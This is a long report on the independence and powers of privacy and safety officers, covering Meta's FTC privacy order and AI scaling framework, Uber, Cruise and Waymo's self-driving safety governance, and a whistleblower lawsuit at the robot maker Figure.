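Meta designates one or more employees as compliance officers to run its privacy programme. One of them must be the chief privacy officer for product. The privacy committee must approve the officers, and Meta can remove one only if a majority of the committee votes for it. Zuckerberg therefore cannot replace an officer who keeps objecting to a project unless he persuades directors who do not work for him. He might still be able to make an officer's job difficult, because the order does not protect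 the officers' pay, staff or budget. It also does not specify whom they report to from day to day.

The directors needed protection too, since Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so Meta had to change its corporate charter. It now takes two-thirds of the votes to remove a committee member on a pretext or for doing the committee's work in good faith. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of the votes in 2019, and Fortune put his share at 61% in 2026. He would need nearly 6 percentage points more, or about one in seven of the votes other shareholders hold.

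However, the two-thirds rule applies only to removal. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, pointed out that directors are seldom removed mid-term anyway. Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Zuckerberg can essentially choose, or decline to re-elect, the members of the nominating committee, who choose the privacy committee. The arrangement protects an officer well against sudden dismissal, but less well against a chief executive who is prepared to change the board over several years.

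### What Zuckerberg has to sign

Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify to the FTC that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements in all material respects, and that the company has corrected or disclosed every material breach it knows of. Once a year, they make a similar certification about the whole order. Each certificate is due within 45 days of the end of the period. Anyone who certifies falsely faces individual civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019).

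Zuckerberg can sign the certificate without investigating first. He may rely on his own knowledge, on written assurances from the staff who run the programme, and on summaries of their privacy reviews and of serious incidents. If a manager wrongly assures him that a safeguard works and he has no reason to doubt it, he could sign an inaccurate certificate without lying.

The officers' job protection and the certificates are stronger together than either would be alone. If an officer had already reported a problem to Zuckerberg in writing, it would be much harder for him to claim ignorance. He would then have to correct the breach, disclose it or sign something he knew to be false. The officers also sign for themselves, so one who thinks the certificate is wrong can refuse. Zuckerberg could not simply appoint somebody more willing, because the privacy committee would have to agree.

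Chopra argued that the certificates aren't based on a clear standard. American executives also certify their companies' financial reports, but an accountant can check those against established rules. There is no comparable rule for how much personal data a social network should collect.

### The outside assessor

An outside firm assesses Meta's privacy programme. Meta selects the firm, but the privacy committee and an FTC official must both approve it, and Meta cannot dismiss it without the committee's consent. The first assessment covered the programme's first 180 days, and later ones cover two years each. The assessor must identify gaps and explain the evidence for its findings, and it cannot rely mainly on what managers tell it. The FTC normally receives each assessment within ten days of its completion.

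The assessor also meets the privacy committee at least once a quarter, and managers must leave the room for part of the meeting. Directors can then ask whether anyone at Meta has withheld documents or played down a problem.

Facebook also had an outside assessor under the 2012 order. Chopra noted that the accounting firm PwC was evaluating the company's privacy practices while serious failures occurred. He warned that a firm may not be very independent of the company that pays it, and Meta still pays for its assessments.

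### A new feature goes through review

In July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, a model that generates and edits pictures. Fortune (2026) reported that people could use it on photos others had posted to public Instagram accounts, without explicit permission, and that many Instagram users were outraged. Meta does not have to publish its privacy reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what its staff concluded about this feature, but the FTC order specifies the steps they had to follow.

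Before launching a new or modified product, staff must assess the risks to users' data and the safeguards against them. They also consider whether users will get enough notice and, if necessary, a chance to consent. They record the result, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

A product that poses a material privacy risk, such as a completely new product, one aimed at children or one that uses biometric data, needs a longer written statement. For the photo tool, the statement would describe which pictures Meta would use, what it would tell the people who had posted them, and whether and how they could consent. It would also list any known safeguards Meta had rejected and explain why. For example, if staff had considered asking each account owner for permission first, the statement should explain why Meta did not.

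The compliance officers send these statements to Zuckerberg and the assessor in a quarterly report, along with a list of all privacy decisions. The assessor must have the statements and the list at least 21 days before the privacy committee's quarterly meeting. If the photo tool launched in early July, it would be covered in the report for the quarter ending in September, and the directors might not discuss it until October or November, when it had been in use for three months or more.

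The order gives Meta's privacy committee briefings and meetings but no right to approve a launch, although an FTC fact sheet describes the committee as reviewing "all material privacy issues and decisions". The order doesn't give the compliance officers a veto either. It requires Meta to document "the decision or recommendation" from a review, but doesn't require an officer to make the decision or managers to follow the recommendation. Unless Meta voluntarily gives the officers a veto, the final decision belongs to whichever manager the company chooses, and ultimately to Zuckerberg.

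The order contains a few prohibitions that no manager can override. For example, Meta must get users' consent before it shares their non-public information with outside companies in a way that materially exceeds their privacy settings. That rule would not have helped people whose already public photos were edited by other users with Meta's own tool.

### The dissenters' objection

The commissioners who supported the settlement thought it would change how Facebook was run. Their joint statement (FTC, 2019) emphasised the two-thirds vote, the assessor's private meetings with directors and the personal certificates. Facebook publicly agreed, and its *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) credited the settlement with "fundamental changes" to how staff built products and handled data.

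Chopra thought the settlement did not address the cause of the problem. Facebook made most of its $55.8 billion in 2018 revenue from advertising, and the more it knew about people, the better it could target ads. The order still let the company decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented the decision. Chopra compared this to asking car makers to write down the pros and cons of seat belts instead of requiring them to install any. The $5 billion penalty equaled about 33 days of revenue, and he suspected it was less than the company had gained by breaking the law.

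The settlement also released Zuckerberg and other executives from liability for earlier breaches, although the majority had cited no sworn testimony from them. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, doubted that the order would have "a meaningful disciplining effect" (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

The order's text supports much of Chopra's case. A compliance officer can make Meta describe a risk but often cannot make it reduce that risk. Chopra probably gave too little weight to the fact that these descriptions go to an assessor whom Zuckerberg cannot dismiss alone, and that the FTC can demand copies. Within three years, an assessor's findings had given the FTC grounds to act against Meta again.

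### The allegations of 2023

In May 2023, the FTC accused Meta of breaking the 2020 order and proposed a tougher one. IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data of users* reported that the commissioners voted 3–0 to start the case. They cited an independent assessor who had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. A group of privacy organisations concluded in EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* that the 2020 order appeared to have been ineffective.

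That may be right, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2023) noted that the FTC had heavily redacted the public version of its allegations, so it was unclear what the assessor had found. This matters because missing paperwork would be much less worrying than product teams regularly skipping their reviews.

The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* gives more detail on two other failures. Meta had told users that an app would stop receiving their non-public information if they had not used it for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it. Messenger Kids was supposed to let children under 13 talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let some children into group chats and video calls with other people. The Messenger Kids errors ended in July 2019, nine months before the 2020 order took effect, and the FTC's allegations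 about the apps end in June 2020. Both failures are therefore better evidence of failure under the 2012 order than under the new structure.

The proposed changes would have partly answered the dissenters. They would have barred Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, which would have removed a reason to collect it. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* highlighted a ban on new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps. This would have given an outsider the power to halt launches, but the power was rather crude, because a weakness in how Meta monitored app developers could have delayed a harmless change to WhatsApp.

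Meta would also have had to list its product changes, apart from simple code fixes, and record whether each one had gone through a privacy review. An assessor could have used the list to look for changes that a team had wrongly classed as too minor to review. For products with material risks, staff would have had to check within 60 days of launch whether the safeguards were working.

Meta called the FTC's move a "political stunt", according to MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data*. Meta had consented to the 2020 order but challenged this move in court, arguing that the FTC was violating due process by acting as both prosecutor and judge (Claims Journal, 2024). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Meta's Bid To Halt FTC Hearing Over Teens' Data* reported that appeals judges refused to halt the case, writing that "longstanding precedent" allowed an agency to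 do both jobs and that Meta had produced no objective sign of bias.

The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a decision, issued by January 2025, on the agency's authority to modify the order. In a 2026 securities filing, Meta still described the order that took effect in April 2020. That order lasts until at least April 2040, and its 20-year term would restart if the government sued Meta in federal court for violating it.

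### Automating the reviews

In 2025, Meta reportedly planned to automate most of its risk reviews. The order requires a privacy review before every new or modified product but does not expressly require a person to conduct it. Meta changes its products constantly, and software could apply the same questions to every routine change, leaving staff more time for difficult cases such as the photo tool.

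Like Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, Meta's review depends heavily on how the product team describes its own project. If engineers call a new use of people's photos a small change to an existing editing tool, the software may approve it before a privacy specialist knows about it.

Meta could measure how often its software approves changes that needed a full written statement by having specialists recheck a random sample. If the software approves 10,000 changes in a quarter, and specialists recheck 200 and find 4 that needed a statement, the error rate is about 2%, which suggests that around 200 of the 10,000 were wrongly approved. The assessor could run the same test. If Meta changes a safeguard partway through a two-year assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately, so a good assessment of the human reviews should not carry over to the automated ones.

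Automation also makes the certificates harder to rely on. The compliance officers can base their certificates partly on assurances from "knowledgeable personnel". An employee who supervises the software, rather than reviewing products personally, may know that the software approved a product but not why the product was acceptable.

### Who decides on Meta's AI models

Meta has a different process for deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. In an earlier version of its frontier safety framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. Meta published the current version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026 with a new model, Muse Spark.

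Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers the framework covers. Staff test each model before and after adding safeguards, and Meta promises to deploy only models that meet the framework's standards. Meta also publishes reports on the test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it is still working on. It concluded that Muse Spark was not capable enough of acting autonomously to pose a risk of loss of control.

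The announcement does not identify the people who make these decisions or explain who can overrule or dismiss them. Meta's internal rules may give them some protection, but the FTC order gives them none unless they are also compliance officers under the order. An employee who refused to approve a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore be easier to remove than a colleague who objected to the model's use of Instagram photos.

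Muse Spark powers Meta's AI assistant, so a single launch can fall under both systems. The privacy review would cover what the assistant does with people's conversations and pictures, and the framework would cover whether the model could help someone break into a power company's computers. Zuckerberg has to certify the privacy programme to the FTC every quarter, but the order does not require him to sign anything about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

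Meta could extend most of its privacy oversight structure to AI safety without waiting for a regulator. The board could require a committee's consent to dismiss the head of model safety, and have outside testers meet that committee without managers present. The penalties for false certification would be harder to copy, because they depend on a signed statement to a government agency. But certification might work better for AI models than for privacy in one respect, because an officer could certify that a model had scored below a stated limit on a dangerous-capability test, and an outside assessor could rerun the test.

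## Chief safety officers at self-driving car companies: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving car companies test unfinished AI on public roads, so they had to decide early who could stop a test or a launch. Uber gave the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, and in 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired a permanent chief safety officer after mishandling a serious crash in 2023. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has a chief safety officer, but a committee makes the final decision on releases.

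### Uber's test programme before and after the Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people to develop self-driving cars. On March 18, 2018, one of its modified Volvos hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a video on her phone.

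The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also blames Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The investigators attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. They listed the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight as further factors.

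Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. That duty fell to the head of operations, who also ran the programme and lacked experience in safety management. US transit rules forbid larger transit agencies from giving one person both the safety and operations roles.

Uber's decision in autumn 2017 to cut the crew of each test car from two people to one shows the conflict between the two jobs most clearly. Uber called the change operational and said it let the company put more cars on the road. A new tablet had made it simpler to record unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to record them while watching the road, with nobody to notice if she picked up her phone. A separate safety manager could have demanded another safeguard in return, but a head of operations who wanted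 more cars on the road would have had to object to their own plan.

The software had flaws that a safety department might also have found. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also was not built to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times by then. The people who designed Uber's operator training knew about this danger, because they taught operators to watch for jaywalkers.

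The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but waited a second before braking in case it was a false alarm. By then a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Each choice had a technical reason, but together they left the distracted operator as the only protection.

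Cameras in Uber's cars recorded its operators, so the company could have learned how often they looked at their phones. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Over about ten months, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Uber could infer little from those figures about the operators nobody had reported, including the one in Tempe. Reviewing a random sample of recordings would have given it a better estimate of how common phone use was.

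Uber stopped testing the day after the Tempe crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a car running the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed the pedestrian.

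Uber also created a safety department under someone with long experience in safety management. The operational safety and training teams moved there from operations, which made them independent of the people developing and testing the cars. A specialist from aviation took over operational safety and began setting up a safety management system. Under such a system, long used by airlines, a company assigns responsibility for safety in writing, looks for risks, keeps checking whether its precautions work, and trains staff to report problems. Uber expected the setup to take four to five years.

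The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but they are hard to judge. Any employee could now request a halt to testing, which is weaker than the right to order one. In their account of the changes, the investigators do not mention a veto for the new head of safety.

### Cruise's crash and the Quinn Emanuel report

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

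California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Self Drive News attributes the suspension to Cruise's failure to disclose certain details in its first meetings with regulators. Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what had gone wrong. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and wrote a 195-page report. According to SFist (2024), the firm blamed much of the mishandling on "a failure of leadership within Cruise".

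The investigators did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* explains that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in several meetings. Staff relied on the video instead of describing the dragging themselves, and nobody made sure that regulators had understood what it showed. An official who could not see it properly might have left without learning the most serious fact about the crash.

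Rogerson (2024) reports in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* that the law firm also found an "us-versus-them mentality". Staff who see regulators as opponents may answer only the questions they are asked. A chief safety officer can counter that habit only if they attend meetings with regulators or approve what the company tells officials.

The findings deserve some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation, as Welch (2024) pointed out in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. Press summaries may introduce further errors. Luu skimmed the full report after reading five news stories about it, and suspected that four of the writers had not read the report.

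### Cruise's chief safety officer

In February 2024, Cruise appointed Steve Kenner as its permanent chief safety officer. Kenner had spent nearly four decades in engineering and car safety, including as Ford's global director of automotive safety and at several self-driving vehicle companies. Two months before his appointment, Cruise had dismissed nine top executives and laid off about 900 people, or 24% of its workforce, according to WardsAuto.

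Cruise put Kenner in charge of its safety management systems and operations. He reported to Craig Glidden, a president of the company and its chief administrative officer, and was to work "in direct partnership" with the board. His position therefore did not depend on the head of engineering, Mo Elshenawy, who was the other president and the chief technology officer. At OpenAI, the head of safety reports to a research executive.

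Kenner's power to stop a launch is less clear. Elshenawy called safety governance "a critical gating factor" in getting the cars back on the road, which suggests that someone had to be satisfied first. But in its announcement, Cruise did not give Kenner a veto, say whether Glidden could overrule him, or require the board's consent to dismiss him. His partnership with the board could have meant candid private meetings or quarterly presentations with Glidden present.

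Meanwhile, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations into Cruise, Smart Cities Dive reported, in addition to those by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the California Public Utilities Commission. The California commission's judge ordered Cruise to file the Quinn Emanuel report along with its settlement offer. In 2024, federal and state authorities penalised the company, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi service.

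Kenner had less than a year as Cruise's chief safety officer before GM withdrew, so his appointment is poor evidence of whether the role is effective. GM's withdrawal does not mean that he failed, because a parent company can abandon an expensive project for many reasons. Cruise was also driving far less than before, so even a year without another serious crash would not have shown that he succeeded.

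The appointment shows that Cruise thought it needed an experienced outsider with some access to directors. Such an officer might not have prevented the failures of October 2023, however. The law firm mainly criticized Cruise's leadership and its dealings with regulators, and an officer who controlled the cars' safety but not the company's disclosures might have had little influence on either. In April 2025, Kenner became chief safety officer at the self-driving truck company Torc (2025), where he reports to the chief executive.

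### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo reviews its driving system before it releases a safety-relevant software update, introduces a new type of vehicle or expands into a new area. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) outlines this process and names Mauricio Peña as chief safety officer. Peña and other Waymo employees describe the process in more detail in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the standard Waymo tries to meet, which is that the remaining danger must be low enough to accept.

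Several of Waymo's twelve criteria concern how the car drives. For example, engineers simulate situations in which another road user does something dangerous, and compare the car's response with that of a model of an attentive, unimpaired human. They predict how many collisions of each severity the car will have per million miles. They also check whether it obeys traffic rules, how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists, how it handles the situations most likely to cause severe injury, and how often it gets stuck and blocks the road.

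The other criteria deal with equipment failures, cyberattacks, untested requirements, software bugs and problems that appear after launch. Some measure the quality of Waymo's own work. If staff rate a risk as higher than "very low" after taking precautions, they must track it until someone resolves it, and the review covers whether they are meeting their deadlines.

Each method has an owner, an expert responsible for carrying it out properly. Before an evaluation begins, the owners recommend the targets that the next release should meet. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, made up of senior technical and managerial staff, reviews these recommendations and sends its own to the Safety Board, which can approve or change them. Fixing the targets in advance makes it harder to lower a standard after a disappointing test, but outsiders cannot check whether Waymo keeps to its targets because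 it does not publish most of them.

Once the release is ready for review, each owner writes a report on it and presents the results. The steering committee weighs the twelve reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release.

The board can also attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the software to a few cars at a time, capping the fleet's total miles, or allowing more miles in one city than in another. Suppose the engineers expect between 0.1 and 0.5 serious crashes per million miles, or one to five over 10 million miles. If the board limits the first stage to 200,000 miles, the expected number falls to between 0.02 and 0.1. Even at the higher rate, the cars would probably finish that stage without a serious crash, so the engineers would have to learn what they could from near misses and minor errors.

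This gives Waymo more choices than yes or no, and a safety officer may find it easier to win a lower mileage cap than a cancelled launch. But a board under pressure to expand may accept a small trial when it should refuse.

None of the criteria automatically outranks the others, and a release that misses one target may still go ahead. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can block a whole deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened. The decision relies so much on judgement that it matters who makes it, but the paper does not name the Safety Board's members. Staff from engineering, product, operations, safety and legal take part at every level, so people who want to launch the service may also help approve it.

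It is unclear whether Peña chairs the Safety Board, has one vote on it or only advises it. Neither of Waymo's 2025 publications mentions a personal veto for him, whom he reports to, who can dismiss him or anyone who can overrule the board. Formally, the board is stronger than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group because a Waymo release needs its approval. But if its members are all employees, as seems likely, Waymo's chief executive could presumably replace them.

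### What Waymo's safety case adds

*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, introduces Waymo's safety case, which has a branch for each of the twelve criteria. In each branch, Waymo has to show that the criterion is reasonable and that the company's method of measuring it can be trusted.

A car might do better than the human model in 95% of the simulated emergencies, but that result may mean very little unless the human model is a fair comparison, the simulator represents braking and visibility accurately, and the scenarios include the kinds of emergency that occur on real roads. Whoever writes the safety case has to state these assumptions and look for evidence against them.

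Waymo gave this work to a team led by certified safety experts who had not developed or carried out the methods they were examining. The owners of the methods checked that the team had described them correctly, and another independent reviewer inside the company looked for bias. This is a sensible way to keep engineers from evaluating their own work. But all these reviewers worked for Waymo or at its request, and Waymo has not given an outside body a role like that of Meta's assessor.

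Safety cases do not determine how much risk is acceptable. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving systems, found no generally effective way to define "safe enough". One participant who used structured safety arguments still had trouble setting the overall standard, which can involve ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. Participants also saw gaps in safety arguments for systems that learn from data.

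### Who approves driverless cars in a new place

Waymo's Safety Board makes the company's internal decision to open in a new city. Even if the software is the same everywhere, the total risk varies with local conditions. A car that handles heavy rain safely may encounter it a few times a year in one city and every week in another. Waymo therefore starts with trials on closed courses and expands its tests on public roads in phases (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By November 2026, it was operating in 15 US cities.

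Whether Waymo also needs outside approval depends on the state. In California, it needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles. After the department approved a larger operating area on November 21, 2025, Waymo submitted the change to the Public Utilities Commission. Either regulator can therefore examine an expansion that the Safety Board has already accepted.

The federal government does not certify self-driving cars before they go on the road. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that federal oversight after launch depends on mandatory crash reports, defect investigations and recalls, and that states have filled some of the gaps piecemeal. In a state with few rules, the approval of Waymo's Safety Board may be the most demanding approval the company needs.

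### Recalls and the freeway ban

The process has had two public tests since 2025. The first began when Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software and said it had finished installing a fix by November 17, 2025.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

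Waymo's second problem was construction zones. In May 2026, it paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars handled them. It then recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Freeway rides resumed, but three cars later entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

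On November 11, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the Highway 101 incident had occurred despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Before returning, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company replied that there had been no injuries or collisions.

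Although the order applied only to California, Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later in November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two faults, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* noted that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway-lane fault.

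Waymo's rules require a review of safety-relevant software updates, so the company presumably reviewed the school bus correction and the changes it made before returning to freeways. If so, it expected them to work better than they did. One possible reason is that a small error rate produces many errors in a large fleet. If cars respond correctly to 99.9% of stopped school buses and meet 5,000 a week, they will pass five a week illegally. The Safety Board might consider that a good result, but parents of children on those buses would probably care more about the five illegal passes than the overall rate.

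Waymo deserves some credit for stopping freeway rides in May and for extending the November halt beyond California, but that halt came after a regulator had acted. Public accounts do not make clear whether Peña or the Safety Board had already recommended keeping the cars off freeways, or both had thought the remaining risk acceptable.

### Why the job is more settled than at AI developers

A robotaxi company can count crashes and miles, which gives its safety officer better evidence than most AI developers have. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises several comparisons with human drivers. One study found that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer crashes reported to police and 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries. Another found that they had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and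 92% fewer for injuries than drivers overall. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver.

Colleagues can also use these figures to argue against a safety officer who is too cautious, because the figures give some idea of what would be lost by delaying. A safety officer at a language model developer has no equivalent of miles driven. People may never discover that a model's answer contributed to a crime, and the disasters that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past cases.

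*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises AI developers for deciding whether individual risks are acceptable without explaining how they judge the total risk. Waymo cannot fully add up its risks either, so its committees use judgement to combine the twelve criteria. But Waymo can compare that judgement with what happens on the road within months.

Regulators also give a car company's safety officer more influence, because a company that could lose its permit has more at stake in an accident than the one in the earlier worked example. Peña can warn colleagues that Waymo could lose its freeway service in California over an unsafe release, and they know that the DMV has imposed such a ban before. An AI developer does not need a separate permit for each city where people use its chatbot.

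Car companies could borrow methods and experienced staff from aviation, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Airlines had already worked out how to collect reports of near misses, assign responsibility for fixing the causes and check that the fixes last. These methods do not guarantee safety, as Boeing's history shows, but a new safety officer can use them instead of developing new ones. They work better for recurring problems, such as cars misreading closed lanes, than for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.

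Self-driving car companies may next show regulators their reasoning about safety before launch. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* lists mandatory submission of safety cases among the federal rules under discussion. Regulators could then question a company's claims before its cars are on the road, such as the claim that they recognise closed lanes.

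## Disputes over safety advice at two robot makers: Figure and Axon

Figure, a Californian company, builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. In September 2025, it dismissed its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel. He sued less than three months later, claiming the company had fired him for warning executives that the robots could badly injure people. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, fell out with its AI ethics board in 2022 over a plan to put armed drones in schools. The board was advisory, and its members could do little more than resign.

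### Gruendel's job at Figure

Most of what outsiders know about Gruendel's work comes from his own complaint. Figure denies his allegations, and no trial has tested them.

Gruendel had worked in robot safety for more than 20 years when he started as principal robotic safety engineer in October 2024, according to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. He alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents or assessing risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in making chips, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*.

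Gruendel appears to have reported to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, since the two held weekly safety meetings at first. But reporting directly to the chief executive helps little if he stops listening. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* describes the meetings becoming fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly, and Adcock allegedly left several of Gruendel's messages unanswered.

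Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved Gruendel's first safety plan but allegedly told him that they disliked written product requirements. He replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety. A lack of written requirements would have weakened his position, because he would have had only his opinion to rely on. If a written rule requires an arm to stop within a certain distance of a person, a test can show that the robot breaks it. Gruendel also claims that the vice president in charge of commercial work told him colleagues would not follow his requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

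### The investors' plan and the impact tests

In early 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel says he wrote a second plan and called a meeting about it, but Adcock skipped the meeting. Gruendel says he then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply.

Investors saw a detailed safety plan that summer. According to Landymore, Gruendel had presented it as "unchangeable", and Gruendel alleges that it contributed to their decision to invest. Edelberg then cut the plan back, which Gruendel warned "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Edelberg could apparently weaken the plan without the investors' knowledge. They could have given Gruendel more influence by writing the plan into their contract and requiring Figure to tell them about any changes.

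In July, Gruendel measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with 20 times the force that causes pain. He estimated that the blow had more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and told Edelberg that staff needed to be kept away from the robots immediately.

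Those tests measured how much harm a blow could do, but not how likely the robot was to hit anyone. Gruendel could cite two near misses. A malfunctioning robot had punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee. Another time, according to Kalil, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. But without a log of such incidents, neither Gruendel nor Adcock could tell how often they happened. Gruendel set up an anonymous survey to find out, and some employees came to him directly instead.

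He then pressed for an emergency stop button to protect staff who worked near the robots. He alleges that Figure cooperated at first but later stopped trying to get the button certified. In August, he found that Edelberg had removed another safety feature because he "did not like the aesthetic appearance". According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, nobody in the safety function had approved the removal. If these allegations are true, Gruendel could investigate and recommend but had no veto, and the chief engineer could overrule him without telling him.

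### Two explanations for the dismissal

The day after the impact tests, Figure's vice president of growth told Gruendel he would get a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". Five weeks later, on September 2, the same executive dismissed him. It is unclear who made the decision, but it was awkward for an executive responsible for growth to dismiss a safety officer.

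Gruendel says Figure attributed his dismissal to a "change in business direction". After he sued, a spokesperson said Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the first or with the July review. But companies sometimes praise employees they are unhappy with, and Figure may have evidence it has not made public. It could also cite a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach", although he was writing about its battery.

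Gruendel filed the complaint in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that none of the claims had reached trial a year later, and its account of the lawsuit mentions no counterclaim by Figure.

Figure has continued to work towards selling home robots. In September 2026, it reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or about 56%, in homes where they had not trained. Adcock has said he will sell to consumers only once the robots have proved safe and reliable. He has also said that Figure has well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, so its own employees would face any danger first.

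An engineer and a manager at other companies have brought similar cases. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* describes the claim of Devin Kim, whom Elon Musk's AI company xAI dismissed in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a dismissed Tesla manager accused the company in July 2026 of overextending the people who monitor its robotaxis. Uber had also overextended its operators before the Tempe crash. Three lawsuits cannot show how often companies punish safety staff, because people who keep quiet or accept a settlement do not appear in court records.

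### What the law protects

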